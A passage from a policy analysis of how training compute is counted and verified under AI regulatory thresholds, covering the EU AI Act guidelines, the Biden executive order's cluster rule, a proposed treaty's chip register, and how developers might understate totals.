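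The exemption for public synthetic data has a similar weakness. The Commission exempts this data because it may be impossible to tell from other public data. That reason is convincing when a developer collects text from the web, but not when a developer generated the data itself and then published it, because that developer knows where the data came from. The exemption as written covers both cases, so a developer can lower its total by publishing a dataset it generated.

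### Copied weights and copied answers

A developer can pass ability from one model to another in two main ways, by starting the new model from the existing model's weights or by training it from scratch on the existing model's outputs. The Commission counts the computation that trained the existing model toward the new model's total only when the new model starts from those weights.

Distillation can transfer a lot of ability from a teacher model to a student model with little compute. In the strongest form of distillation, the student sees the score that the teacher gives to every possible next word, which contains more information than the teacher's final choice alone. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and Epoch AI puts its compute budget at 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. More recently, Meta distilled the smaller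 Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Epoch AI separates the computation into three parts: training the teacher, running it to produce the scores, and training the student. A rule that counts only the student's training can classify a capable model as a small one.

The main argument for counting a teacher model's computation toward its student's total is that a developer could otherwise train a very large teacher, keep it private, and sell only students whose own totals are below the threshold. If the teacher is on the EU market and above 10^25 FLOP, its provider already has systemic-risk duties for it, but those duties don't cover a student that another company trains from the teacher's answers.

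There are also good arguments against counting the teacher's computation toward the student's total, though the Commission doesn't give any. Doing so gives the student a larger total than the teacher, even though the student is usually the weaker model. As with copies of a model's weights, the full amount could be added to the total of each of hundreds of students. The teacher might also have had a teacher, so the rule would have to specify how many generations to go back. And a developer that pays to use another company's model over the internet usually can't know how much computation was used to train it.

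These problems are reasons not to add the two figures together, but they don't show that the teacher is irrelevant. A law could treat a student of a systemic-risk model as a candidate for evaluation, whatever the student's own total. The developer would only need to know that the teacher was above the threshold, not by how much. Heim and his co-authors took a narrower middle position. They would count the process in which a teacher supplies detailed scores during the student's training, because they see it as part of that training, but not the training of separate models that merely generate data. They also listed distillation among their unsettled questions.

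The Commission's rule is less clear when a provider distils its own model. The guidelines elsewhere treat everything a provider does after the main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they name distillation as one of the techniques that make a model hard to delimit. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, concludes that a smaller variant is still a general-purpose model if the larger one it came from met the test. This seems to conflict with the annex, which excludes the parent's training computation even when the two count as the same model. The two positions can be reconciled if the smaller variant keeps the status of the model it belongs to and the annex matters only when a student's total has to be calculated separately. Under that reading, a provider couldn't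 escape its duties by shrinking its own systemic-risk model, but a different company could train a similar student without inheriting them.

When a developer copies a model's weights, the computation used to train them could be counted more than once. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two copies, trains each copy further with 10^24 FLOP, and then averages their weights into one model. The total is 7 × 10^24 FLOP if the base counts once, but 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, if it counts once for each copy. The Commission includes the computation "used to train the combined model weights", which doesn't expressly settle how many times to count the base. Heim and his co-authors would count it once, and that must be right, because the developer performed those operations only once. They also warn that merging two separately trained models adds up their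 computation but not their capabilities, so a strict rule could discourage a useful technique.

Excluding reward models from the total is easier to defend when they are small, but they may not stay small. A developer might generate and score millions of answers to train one. When OpenAI's system reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, its researchers attributed part of the success to a "universal verifier" and reward models. If a better reward model makes the model trained with it more capable, the computation used to train the reward model has contributed to those capabilities and so meets the Commission's general test for counting.

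### Discarded branches

Developers often copy a partly trained model, train the copies in different ways and keep one. The Forum would leave out the computation spent on the discarded copies. The Commission has no specific rule for them, but it excludes computation that helps only through what people learn from it, which covers many cases. The exclusion applies, for example, if a copy turns out badly and the staff conclude that they should use a different setting.

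A developer could also train five branches as competitors and release whichever scores best. This works even if nobody learns anything from the other four. It is the same process as generating 100 samples and keeping ten, and the Commission's reason for counting rejected samples also applies, since the developer had to train all five branches to find the best. It would be more consistent to count the losing branches and exclude those that only informed a later decision. Read literally, the exclusion also wouldn't cover an automated search that tries many settings and feeds the best ones into the next run, because no person learns from the results.

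Counting every discarded branch would make the rule harder to manipulate, because developers can label almost any branch as research after the event. The total would also reflect the resources behind a model, which may indicate how advanced its developer is. But it would be a worse measure of the model itself. If an experienced team succeeds at the first attempt and a less experienced one needs three, they may release equally capable models with very different totals. The less experienced team could then face stricter rules because it made more mistakes.

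Counting all computation by default is still attractive, because every exemption gives developers a reason to move computation into it. Heim and his co-authors start from that default but exempt synthetic data, auxiliary models and discarded branches. They expect any definition to encourage designs that comply technically while avoiding its purpose. A wider total captures more of what a developer did, but it may not rank models any better by what they can do, because some operations improve a model more than others. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10% extra computation for reasoning training. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, though part of the gain came from letting the model work for longer on each question. Epoch AI estimates that the same amount of extra pre-training would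 have made almost no difference.

### Work that only reduces risk

A threshold can discourage safety work if the computation used for that work counts toward it. A developer at 9.95 × 10^24 FLOP would exceed 10^25 if it used another 10^23 to teach its model to refuse requests for help with weapons. It could avoid the systemic-risk duties by skipping that training, contrary to the law's purpose.

The Commission removes part of this incentive by excluding evaluations and red-teaming that are purely diagnostic, so a developer can test a model as much as it likes without adding to the total. If the developer then trains the model on the transcripts, that training counts, because the Commission includes any computation that directly contributes to parameter updates and makes no exception for safety. The recital arguably supports a wider exclusion, since it refers to activities intended to enhance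 capabilities, and teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is intended to limit what people can do with it.

A wider exclusion would leave out all work done only to reduce risk. This would be hard to apply because developers often use the same round of training, with the same human ratings, to teach a model both to refuse harmful requests and to answer ordinary ones better. A developer could then label the whole round as safety work. A workable exclusion would cover only a separate round of training with its own data, and would require the developer to show that the model's general abilities had not improved afterwards. A separate filter needs no exclusion under the Forum's approach, because it is a different model.

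Safety training probably takes little compute in most cases. Heim and his co-authors estimated that fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3 405B model on example conversations took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1% of its pre-training compute. If safety training takes a similar amount, excluding it would affect only developers very close to the threshold. The exclusion might still be worth having, because those are the developers with a reason to cut safety work.

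### One project under each rule

A hypothetical company, Cedar, pre-trains a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and uses another 10^24 FLOP for post-training. It licenses another company's proprietary model, which took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, as a teacher and runs it on Cedar's chips to generate practice problems. Generating the problems takes 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Cedar keeps a tenth of them, all private. Cedar also uses 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on training branches that it discards after learning what went wrong.

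| What counts | Total in FLOP | Above 10^25? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pre-training and post-training only | 7 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus the practice problems Cedar kept | 7.25 × 10^24 | No |
| EU guidelines: the same, plus the problems it rejected | 9.5 × 10^24 | No |
| EU guidelines, plus discarded branches | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| EU guidelines, plus discarded branches and the teacher's training | 4.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

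The first row is also the likely result under the state laws and under the test that Heim and his co-authors proposed, since other models could use the practice problems too. Under the Commission's rules, Cedar's model is 5% below the threshold. Adding the discarded branches puts it over, although they are the smallest of the disputed items apart from the problems Cedar kept. The teacher's training is 20 times larger than the branches, but once the branches count, adding it only moves the model further above the threshold. None of the totals reaches the 10^26 threshold in the American laws. A project ten times the size would cross that threshold at the row that adds the discarded branches.

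Cedar could lower its EU total to 7 × 10^24 by publishing the practice problems. If it had used the branches as competing candidates for release, the Commission would have a good argument for counting them, which would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25.

If the teacher were an open-weight model, the EU total would stay at 9.5 × 10^24. The Commission excludes a teacher's training whether or not the weights are public, and it would still count Cedar's use of the teacher to write private data. Under a wider rule that counts proprietary teachers but exempts resources anyone can download, switching to an open-weight teacher would lower the total from 4.1 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold because of the discarded branches. The reason for such an exemption is that an open model gives Cedar no advantage over its competitors, but Cedar's own model would be just as capable as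 with a proprietary teacher.

Under the Commission's rules, the method of transfer matters more than the licence. If Cedar had trained the teacher itself and started the new model from the teacher's weights, with every other step unchanged, the 3 × 10^25 FLOP used to produce those weights would count, and the EU total would be 3.95 × 10^25.

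## How accurately can these inputs be measured and checked?

Cedar's EU total in the last example was 5% below the threshold, a smaller margin than anyone can measure. Developers estimate training compute from other records. Heim and his co-authors stress in their study for the Joint Research Centre that the usual methods only approximate the true figure, partly because software settings and the chips' instruction sets affect the count. The European Commission lets providers use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. Its guidelines describe two methods, one that starts from the chips and one that starts from the model.

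### Estimating from the chips

The hardware formula is:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips achieved. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results.

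The Commission applies the formula to a language model with a billion parameters, which it calls Model H. The developer used 370,000 hours of H100 time, so N × L is about 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. An H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and the Commission assumes 50% utilisation. Multiplying these gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

Utilisation is usually the least certain number in the formula. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish, and Heim and his co-authors give a typical range of 20 to 60% for language models. That range puts Model H's total between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23. Peak speed can also be entered wrongly, because an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so if a developer trained in 8-bit but entered the 16-bit speed with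 the same utilisation, it would report about half the true total.

The hardware formula works for any training method, which is the main reason Heim and his co-authors prefer it for regulation. It also reveals less about the model's design. But it can't easily separate computation that counts from computation that doesn't. If two jobs share a chip, current tools can't measure how much of the chip each one used. A developer could run the two kinds of work on separate chips, but that might slow training. Heim and his co-authors therefore advise against excluding particular techniques from the total, although their own definition excludes several.

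### Estimating from the model

The architecture formula needs no records from the chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass takes about four, for a total of six. D counts a token each time the model trains on it. One of the Commission's example models trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

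The Commission offers this formula for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and Heim and his co-authors would count only those toward P. If a model has 600 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, entering the full number would overstate its compute by a factor of 15.

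Training on long texts requires computation that the formula omits, because the model compares each token with the others around it. The effect is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which did about 5% of its training on texts of 131,000 tokens, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The Commission's test for when the omission is safe is too loose to be much use. The number of parameters must be well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input, so a model with a billion parameters would pass with inputs of several hundred million tokens.

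Reinforcement learning causes a larger error in compute estimates. The model first generates answers, which takes a forward pass for every token, and then trains on some of them. If it generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, generation takes 20 operations per parameter and training takes six. Applying the formula only to the training tokens would miss more than three-quarters of the compute. This omission mattered little when, as Epoch AI found, pre-training was nearly all of a model's compute.

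Computation that uses unusual arithmetic is even harder to measure. BitNet is a model design that replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on one-bit numbers. Heim and his co-authors suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for such models, a figure they got by dividing 6 by BitNet's estimated energy saving of about 38-fold. But using less energy per operation doesn't mean performing fewer operations, and they themselves recommend counting operations equally at any precision. With the smaller number, a run of 10^26 operations would appear as 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's threshold.

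### One model, two answers

The Commission doesn't name Model H, but the model's size, chip type and training hours match those in Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*, the public information page (or "model card") for a small open-weight model. The card also gives the two inputs to the architecture formula, 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion tokens. Six times their product is about 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly a tenth of the Commission's figure. This result is below the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, while the Commission's figure is above it.

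For the two formulas to agree, Meta's chips would have had to run at about 5% utilisation, far below the usual range. Meta doesn't publish the utilisation, so the reason for the gap has to be inferred. The chips probably ran below the 50% that the Commission assumed, since small models tend to use large chips less efficiently. The hours may also include work that the formula based on parameters and tokens misses. Meta's token count covers only pre-training, but the model also went through several rounds of post-training. Meta made the model partly by pruning, or removing parameters from a larger network, so the chip time would include any hours spent on that network, while the formula counts only the 1.23 billion parameters that remained. Meta also trained the model on the outputs of two larger Llama models, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because the model card lists the time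 for producing those outputs separately.

The Commission used eight models, including Model H, to justify the 10^23 threshold. Model H has the highest compute total of the eight, but the architecture formula would give it the lowest. The threshold doesn't depend on Model H, because six of the other seven models are at or above 10^23. But the example shows that outsiders can be unsure which side of a threshold a model is on even when its developer publishes good records.

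Such a large gap is unusual. Heim and his co-authors compared the two methods on 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Earlier research found that they usually agree within a factor of two. But the developers of these models had disclosed enough for both calculations, and more secretive developers may keep worse records or use more complicated methods.

### What the 30% margin allows

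The Commission measures the 30% margin from the reported figure. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so the model could be above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 even though the reported figure is 20% below it. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25, the true total could be on either side of the threshold. The provider has to document its method, assumptions and uncertainty, but the annex has no rule for a range that crosses the threshold.

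The margin exists partly because providers have to make estimates before training ends. According to Heim and his co-authors, a developer knows only a model's approximate size three to twelve months before training, and has a final configuration in the last two weeks before training starts. They recommend that the developer notify the Commission during those two weeks, when it has committed the chips but not yet used them.

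The choice of method can change an estimate by more than the 30% margin. Suppose one formula gives 8 × 10^24 and the other gives 1.12 × 10^25, a gap equal to the average in the study. A provider that sincerely trusts the lower figure can report it, and the top of its 30% range would still be below the higher figure. Heim and his co-authors would require both figures and take their geometric mean (the square root of their product), which here is about 9.5 × 10^24. An annex to the study instead recommends the harmonic mean, which gives 9.3 × 10^24. Averaging reduces the benefit to a provider of picking the convenient method, but it doesn't correct an error that both calculations share, such as leaving out the same round of training.

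They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. This would save most developers work, but it is risky near a threshold. If the tracked work comes to 8.5 × 10^24 and the rest is just under a fifth of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10^25, which is over a threshold of 10^25. The study defends the allowance partly on the grounds that thresholds operate on tenfold differences, but that doesn't help a provider this close to one.

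### Checking a declared total

Heim says one advantage of using training compute is that outsiders can verify it. A regulator has to check for evasion by developers who report too low a total or don't declare a training run at all.

For a declared run, the simplest check is to compare the results of the two formulas. The AI Act already requires providers to document training compute, training time and energy use, and to give these records to the AI Office on request. Heim and his co-authors would treat a difference of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. That margin seems too wide to catch much, since a developer could understate one figure fivefold without being flagged. It could also flag honest developers, because the gap for Llama 3.2 1B is just under tenfold.

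The two formulas are also less independent than they look. Developers often calculate utilisation by dividing the number of tokens the chips processed each second by the maximum possible for a model of that size. That calculation already uses the parameters and tokens in the architecture formula, so putting the result into the hardware formula gives roughly the same answer, even if both leave out the same work. A regulator would learn more by asking whether the utilisation is plausible for that kind of training. A dishonest developer could also invent a consistent set of numbers, and the study acknowledges that comparison alone can't expose this.

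Records from someone other than the developer are better evidence than the developer's own. For example, a regulator could estimate chip-hours from electricity use, but only if the electricity was metered. Meta's emissions figures for Llama 3.2 wouldn't help, because Meta calculated them from the training hours and the chips' peak power.

Cloud companies can provide another check, since they record which chips a customer rented, how they were connected and for how long. A customer that had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for three months was probably training a large model. These records give an upper limit on how much computing the training used, but they don't show exactly what the chips were doing. They are also less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, or when a developer splits its work between several cloud companies. About 75% of data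 centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need help from other governments or voluntary disclosure. Heim and his co-authors suggest that developers could ask their cloud company for the records as proof of compliance.

A regulator could also estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. This requires no private records and works for undeclared runs too. But distillation and better training methods produce models that score well for their compute, so a surprisingly high score is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove that the developer lied.

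### Finding undeclared training

A regulator looking for undeclared training first needs to know who has enough chips. Heim and his co-authors suggest keeping a map of large clusters and their owners. Some of this information is public. Meta, for example, announced that it was buying 350,000 H100s. Governments could get more by requiring owners to report large clusters, as the Biden executive order did, or by requiring chip sellers to report large sales. Satellite images and energy monitoring might reveal unreported clusters, but Heim and his co-authors would use such intrusive methods only on developers already under suspicion.

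A map of who owns the chips doesn't show who rents them. To identify renters, the study proposes "know your customer" rules like those banks follow to prevent money laundering. A cloud company would identify anyone renting more than a set amount of computing power, and a regulator could compare those customers with the models on the EU market. The Biden order included a basic version of these rules for foreign customers.

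Employees may know about an undeclared run even when no outside record shows it. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the study recommends secure channels for anonymous reports from staff at AI developers and cloud companies. Whistleblowers are especially useful against developers that falsify all their records consistently. But regulators can't count on one coming forward, and a small project has fewer potential witnesses.

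Some researchers have proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors. These chips could expose both false totals and undeclared runs, but the technology wasn't available when Heim and his co-authors wrote in 2025, and it would need cooperation between governments, chipmakers and developers around the world.

### Who has the records

The formulas are only as good as the records behind them, and those vary with the kind of input.

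| Input | Who has the records | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips the developer owns | The developer | Good for the total; poor for separating jobs that share a chip; few outside records except electricity use |
| Rented cloud time | The developer and the cloud company | Good, with two sets of records to compare; weaker if the developer uses several cloud companies |
| Queries to another company's model | The buyer has the token count and the bill; the seller has the model's size and chip time | Poor for the buyer; good for the seller, which may not share them |
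| Volunteer hardware | Each volunteer, and perhaps a coordinator | Patchy for chip time; good for tokens if the project's software logs them |
| Synthetic data | The developer if it generated the data; the seller if it bought the data; usually nobody if it scraped the data | From good to nonexistent |
| Inherited weights | The original developer, which may publish a summary | Varies; a public card may support two very different totals |

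The problem with large clusters is too much data. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so Heim and his co-authors suggest that regulators accept cluster-wide averages instead of a separate log for every chip.

The hardware formula can't be used for a volunteer project if nobody knows what kind of chip each volunteer used or how long it ran. But if the coordinator knows the model's size and how many tokens it trained on, the architecture formula still gives a reasonable estimate of the compute that went into training the model. This estimate leaves out work that volunteers did but the project rejected.

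Purchased queries are harder to measure. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of graded answers, drew on 17 models, and the companies behind many of them haven't disclosed their compute.

### Is difficulty a reason to leave an input out?

Leaving out an input because it is hard to measure amounts to estimating it at zero. This weakens the argument, which developers sometimes make, that a law shouldn't count what they can't measure. The argument still has some force, because counting such inputs would make the total depend on guesswork, and two honest companies with the same training process could end up with different duties.

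Counting an estimate is more accurate than counting zero unless the estimate is more than double the true amount. If a developer estimates that it used 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to generate data, and the true figure is 1.5 × 10^24, the estimate is off by 10^24, whereas leaving the item out would be off by 1.5 × 10^24. When the uncertainty is very large, the developer could count the lowest plausible figure, which is better than counting nothing.

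A large uncertainty about one input may matter little to the total. Suppose a company buys a trillion tokens of answers from a model that uses somewhere between 20 billion and 200 billion parameters for each token. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the answers took between 4 × 10^22 and 4 × 10^23 FLOP, excluding the compute used to process the questions. The estimates differ by a factor of ten, but they are only 0.4% and 4% of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

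An itemised report would let a regulator see which uncertainties matter. The provider would list each kind of work separately, with an estimate, a range and the method behind it. This goes a little further than the documentation the Commission already expects. Cedar's report might look like this, with hypothetical ranges:

| Item | Estimate (10^24 FLOP) | Range (10^24 FLOP) | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
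| Pre-training | 6 | 5.4 to 6.6 | Both formulas |
| Post-training | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | Chip logs |
| Practice problems, including rejected ones | 2.5 | 1.25 to 3.75 | Chip time shared with other jobs |
| Total | 9.5 | 7.45 to 11.55 | Sum |

Cedar's estimate for the practice problems could be off by half, but even if every error goes the same way, the total is within 22% of the central figure, which is inside the Commission's margin. If Cedar left the problems out because they were hard to measure, its total would fall by 26% to 7 × 10^24 and would appear to be safely below the threshold. The full report shows the regulator that the total might be above 10^25 and that better records for the practice problems would probably be enough to determine whether it is.

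The stronger objection to counting these inputs is that a regulator can't check them. A developer that wants to avoid the rules can report the low end of every estimated range, while a careful one reports its best estimate and takes on more duties. If developers must report each input separately, a dishonest one has to make specific claims that an employee or a cloud company's records could contradict, though this doesn't solve the problem. Exempting an input would let the developer leave it out without lying.

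A developer has no basis for even a low estimate of some inputs, such as model-written text on scraped web pages. Any number it reported for them would add an invented figure to the total. The developer can still report where and when it collected the text, so the regulator at least knows the input exists.

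## Should computing capacity count, or only its use?

The formulas in the last section estimate how many operations went into a model. A regulator could avoid most of that estimating by counting chips instead, because a cluster's size limits how many operations it can perform in a month. But the cluster's owner could then have regulatory duties without training any models.

A threshold can measure computation performed, planned or possible. Only possible computation resembles "potential to emit" in air law. A training plan is more like a plant owner's forecast of how many hours the plant will run, which air law ignores.

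### The Biden order's cluster rule

Executive Order 14110 set a threshold for computing clusters as well as one for models. According to Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, it covered a cluster in a single data centre with networking of 100 gigabits per second and a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10^20 FLOP per second. Companies had to report the existence and location of such clusters even if they had never trained a large model on them.

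Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s with 16-bit numbers, or about 50,000 with 8-bit numbers. The networking condition matters because chips constantly exchange results when they train a model together. Poorly connected chips are therefore much less useful for training than well-connected chips with the same peak speed.

At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the threshold performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second and would reach the order's 10^26 threshold for models in about 29 days. Smaller clusters could also reach it, given more time: the 32,000 H100s in the first section's example would need about three months. Their combined peak speed is only 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second, which is below the cluster threshold, so their owner would have had to report the training run but not the cluster.

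The Commerce Department tried to turn these duties into a regulation with the Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that companies would have had to report every quarter and answer the Bureau's follow-up questions. The Bureau took comments until 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked the order three months later, and the Bureau doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

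### Planned training in the EU

The EU AI Act's compute thresholds cover planned training but not clusters. The European Commission expects a provider to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before starting the large pre-training run. If the estimate meets the 10^25 threshold, the provider must notify the Commission "without delay", and within two weeks at most. If it doesn't, the provider should keep tracking actual and expected compute throughout the model's life, and notify the Commission if the forecast changes.

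This is initially more lenient than air law. A developer that plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP can rely on its plan, even if its cluster could perform 50 times as much computation that year. But it can't extend the run past the threshold without telling the Commission.

A provider that contests its model's systemic-risk status keeps its duties until the Commission informs it that its argument has succeeded.

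A cluster at the Biden order's capacity threshold, running at 40% utilisation, would pass 10^25 FLOP in under three days and reach about 4.8 × 10^25 in two weeks. A provider that finalised its plan on the day training began could therefore meet the two-week limit and still notify the Commission after training had used nearly five times the 10^25 threshold. The words "without delay" should prevent this, but a fixed deadline before training would be safer.

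In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Heim and his co-authors recommend that the provider, having sent its first notice when it committed its chips, send more detail when training ends and again when the model is final. They also note that some developers may update their models continuously instead of training them in separate runs, which would leave no single moment of commitment. They suggest that such a developer notify the Commission when it adopts a training schedule that would exceed the threshold within a set period. The regulator would have to choose that period, because almost any continuous schedule eventually exceeds any threshold.

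### A register of small clusters

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the lowest capacity threshold in a detailed proposal. It is by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22 FLOP. They acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

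To enforce these limits, the treaty would cover any cluster with more computing speed or chip memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, were connected at over 25 gigabits per second between machines, or worked together on the same job. Within 120 days, countries would have to move their clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the clusters' locations, chips and connections. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

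The limit of 16 chips only makes sense together with a time limit. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit speed, 16 H100s perform about 2 × 10^23 operations a year, so they would need five years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic, and get two years. On the same assumptions, the cluster would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 in 7.3 days. The register would therefore make a banned training run impractically slow on unregistered chips, but it would do little to stop someone from carrying out a smaller run without the required approval.

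It would also leave a gap for existing models. The treaty bans more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on any model that predates it. On the assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, 16 H100s could exceed that limit in about 73 days. Someone could therefore download an existing model and break the ban without owning enough chips to register.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the thresholds in eight proposals for international agreements, at an assumed 40% utilisation throughout. Two other proposals in the paper have capacity thresholds, which the table below lists under the names Miotti and Aguirre.

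| Peak speed (FLOP per second) | What happens above it | FLOP in a year | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) | Scher and colleagues: register and monitor | 2 × 10^23 | 50 years | 500 years |
| 10^17 | Miotti: license or monitor | 1.3 × 10^24 | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10^18 | Aguirre: license or monitor | 1.3 × 10^25 | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 10^19 | Miotti: prohibit | 1.3 × 10^26 | 29 days | 9.5 months |
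| 10^20 | Aguirre: prohibit; Biden order: report | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3 days | 29 days |

Each capacity threshold implies a time limit, intended or not. Aguirre would regulate clusters above 10^18 FLOP per second and models above 10^25 FLOP, so a cluster just under his capacity threshold would need nine and a half months to train a regulated model. Under the Biden order, a cluster just below the capacity threshold would need only 29 days. To cover every cluster that could reach 10^26 FLOP within a year, the order would have needed a capacity threshold of about 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second, less than a tenth of the one it set.

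### Why count chips?

A regulator that knows where the large computing clusters are can ask about a training run before it starts, while a threshold for completed computation applies only once the model is finished or nearly finished.

Large clusters are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100s would be easy to spot from its size and power use, and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Visibility is therefore a good argument for a threshold like the Biden order's, but a weak one for a threshold of 16 chips, because governments would have to rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and informants to find clusters that small.

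Computing capacity is harder to understate than its use. The owner multiplies the number of chips by their published peak speed, and doesn't need to estimate utilisation or decide whether rejected synthetic data counts. Peak speed depends on the number format, so Scher and colleagues multiply it by the number of bits in the format, which gives an H100 about the same score in 8-bit and 16-bit formats.

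A use threshold depends much more than a capacity threshold on what the owner chooses to report. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 20% of its data centre for training and 80% for inference (running finished models to answer users), when the whole site is actually training one model. If the regulator believed the claim, it would record a run of 10^26 FLOP as 2 × 10^25, far below the American thresholds. The false claim would make no difference under a capacity rule.

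These advantages depend on dangerous training needing a large cluster in one place. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) examines whether developers could avoid registration by spreading the work, a question the next section discusses. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds the condition that models below the training threshold remain safe. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capacity threshold of 16 H100s would have to drop to about five after one year and below two after two years to give the same protection, and after three years it would have to cover a single chip. Scher and colleagues want to restrict AI research partly for this reason, because they don't think governments should monitor ordinary people's computers.

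### Inference, weather and landlords

The main objection to capacity rules is that most computing isn't frontier training. A company might use a 10^20 cluster only to answer customers' questions with a model that someone else trained, and a weather agency might use one for forecasting. The Commission doesn't treat a model trained specifically to predict the weather as general-purpose, however much computation its training took, so a capacity rule could impose duties for work that the model rules were meant to exclude.

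Cloud companies are the hardest case. Suppose one rents out a cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP per second to 500 customers, none of whom trains a model above 10^23 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, the cluster still performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year, which is more than 12 times the American threshold for a single model. The total is large only because it adds together unrelated work done in the same building. If one customer trained a frontier model, the cloud company would know how many chips the customer rented but probably not what the model could do.

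Computing capacity is a reasonable trigger for registration and security duties, but a poor one for duties that concern a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) divides the requirements on AI companies into four groups: notifying the government before a frontier training run, describing security measures, reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and sharing safety test results. A cloud company can report its data centre and describe its security without knowing anything about its customers' models, but it can't share test results for a model that it didn't train or that doesn't exist.

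Registration is a small burden when the threshold is 100,000 chips, because few organisations have that many and they already keep the records. At 16 chips it would affect many universities and small companies, some of which might have to move their chips to another building and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider that onerous, since cloud customers already work this way. A 16-chip threshold would be harder to justify for a government that only wanted developers to publish safety plans.

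### Can an owner promise not to train?

An engine's owner can avoid a major-source air pollution permit by accepting an enforceable limit on the hours the engine runs. Letting cloud companies and weather agencies accept a similar limit on AI training, in return for lighter duties, could make capacity rules fairer to them.

An annual limit on hours wouldn't work, though. If the owner of a 10^20 cluster promised to train on it for no more than 28 days a year, just short of the time needed to reach 10^26, they could still train one model for 28 days in December and another 28 in January. That would total 1.9 × 10^26 without breaking the promise. The cap would have to limit the computation that goes into any one model, however many years that takes, and whoever checked it would need to know which jobs belonged to the same model.

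For rented chips, regulators can start with the cloud company's records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's total with the hardware formula, compare it with the hours they billed, and report it twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security or an accredited auditor. These totals give only an upper limit on training compute, but that is often enough to check a cap. A customer that used a total of 10^24 FLOP can't have trained a 10^25 FLOP model on that company's chips in that period, and regulators can establish this without inspecting the customer's work. Only the few customers with large totals would need a closer look.

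Reports twice a year would come too late to prevent a breach. In six months, a 10^20 cluster could perform 6.3 × 10^26 operations, enough for six models at the American threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes requiring cloud companies to refuse computing power above a set amount to any customer whose identity they haven't verified. This would stop anonymous customers in advance, and the audit would catch identified customers that broke their commitments.

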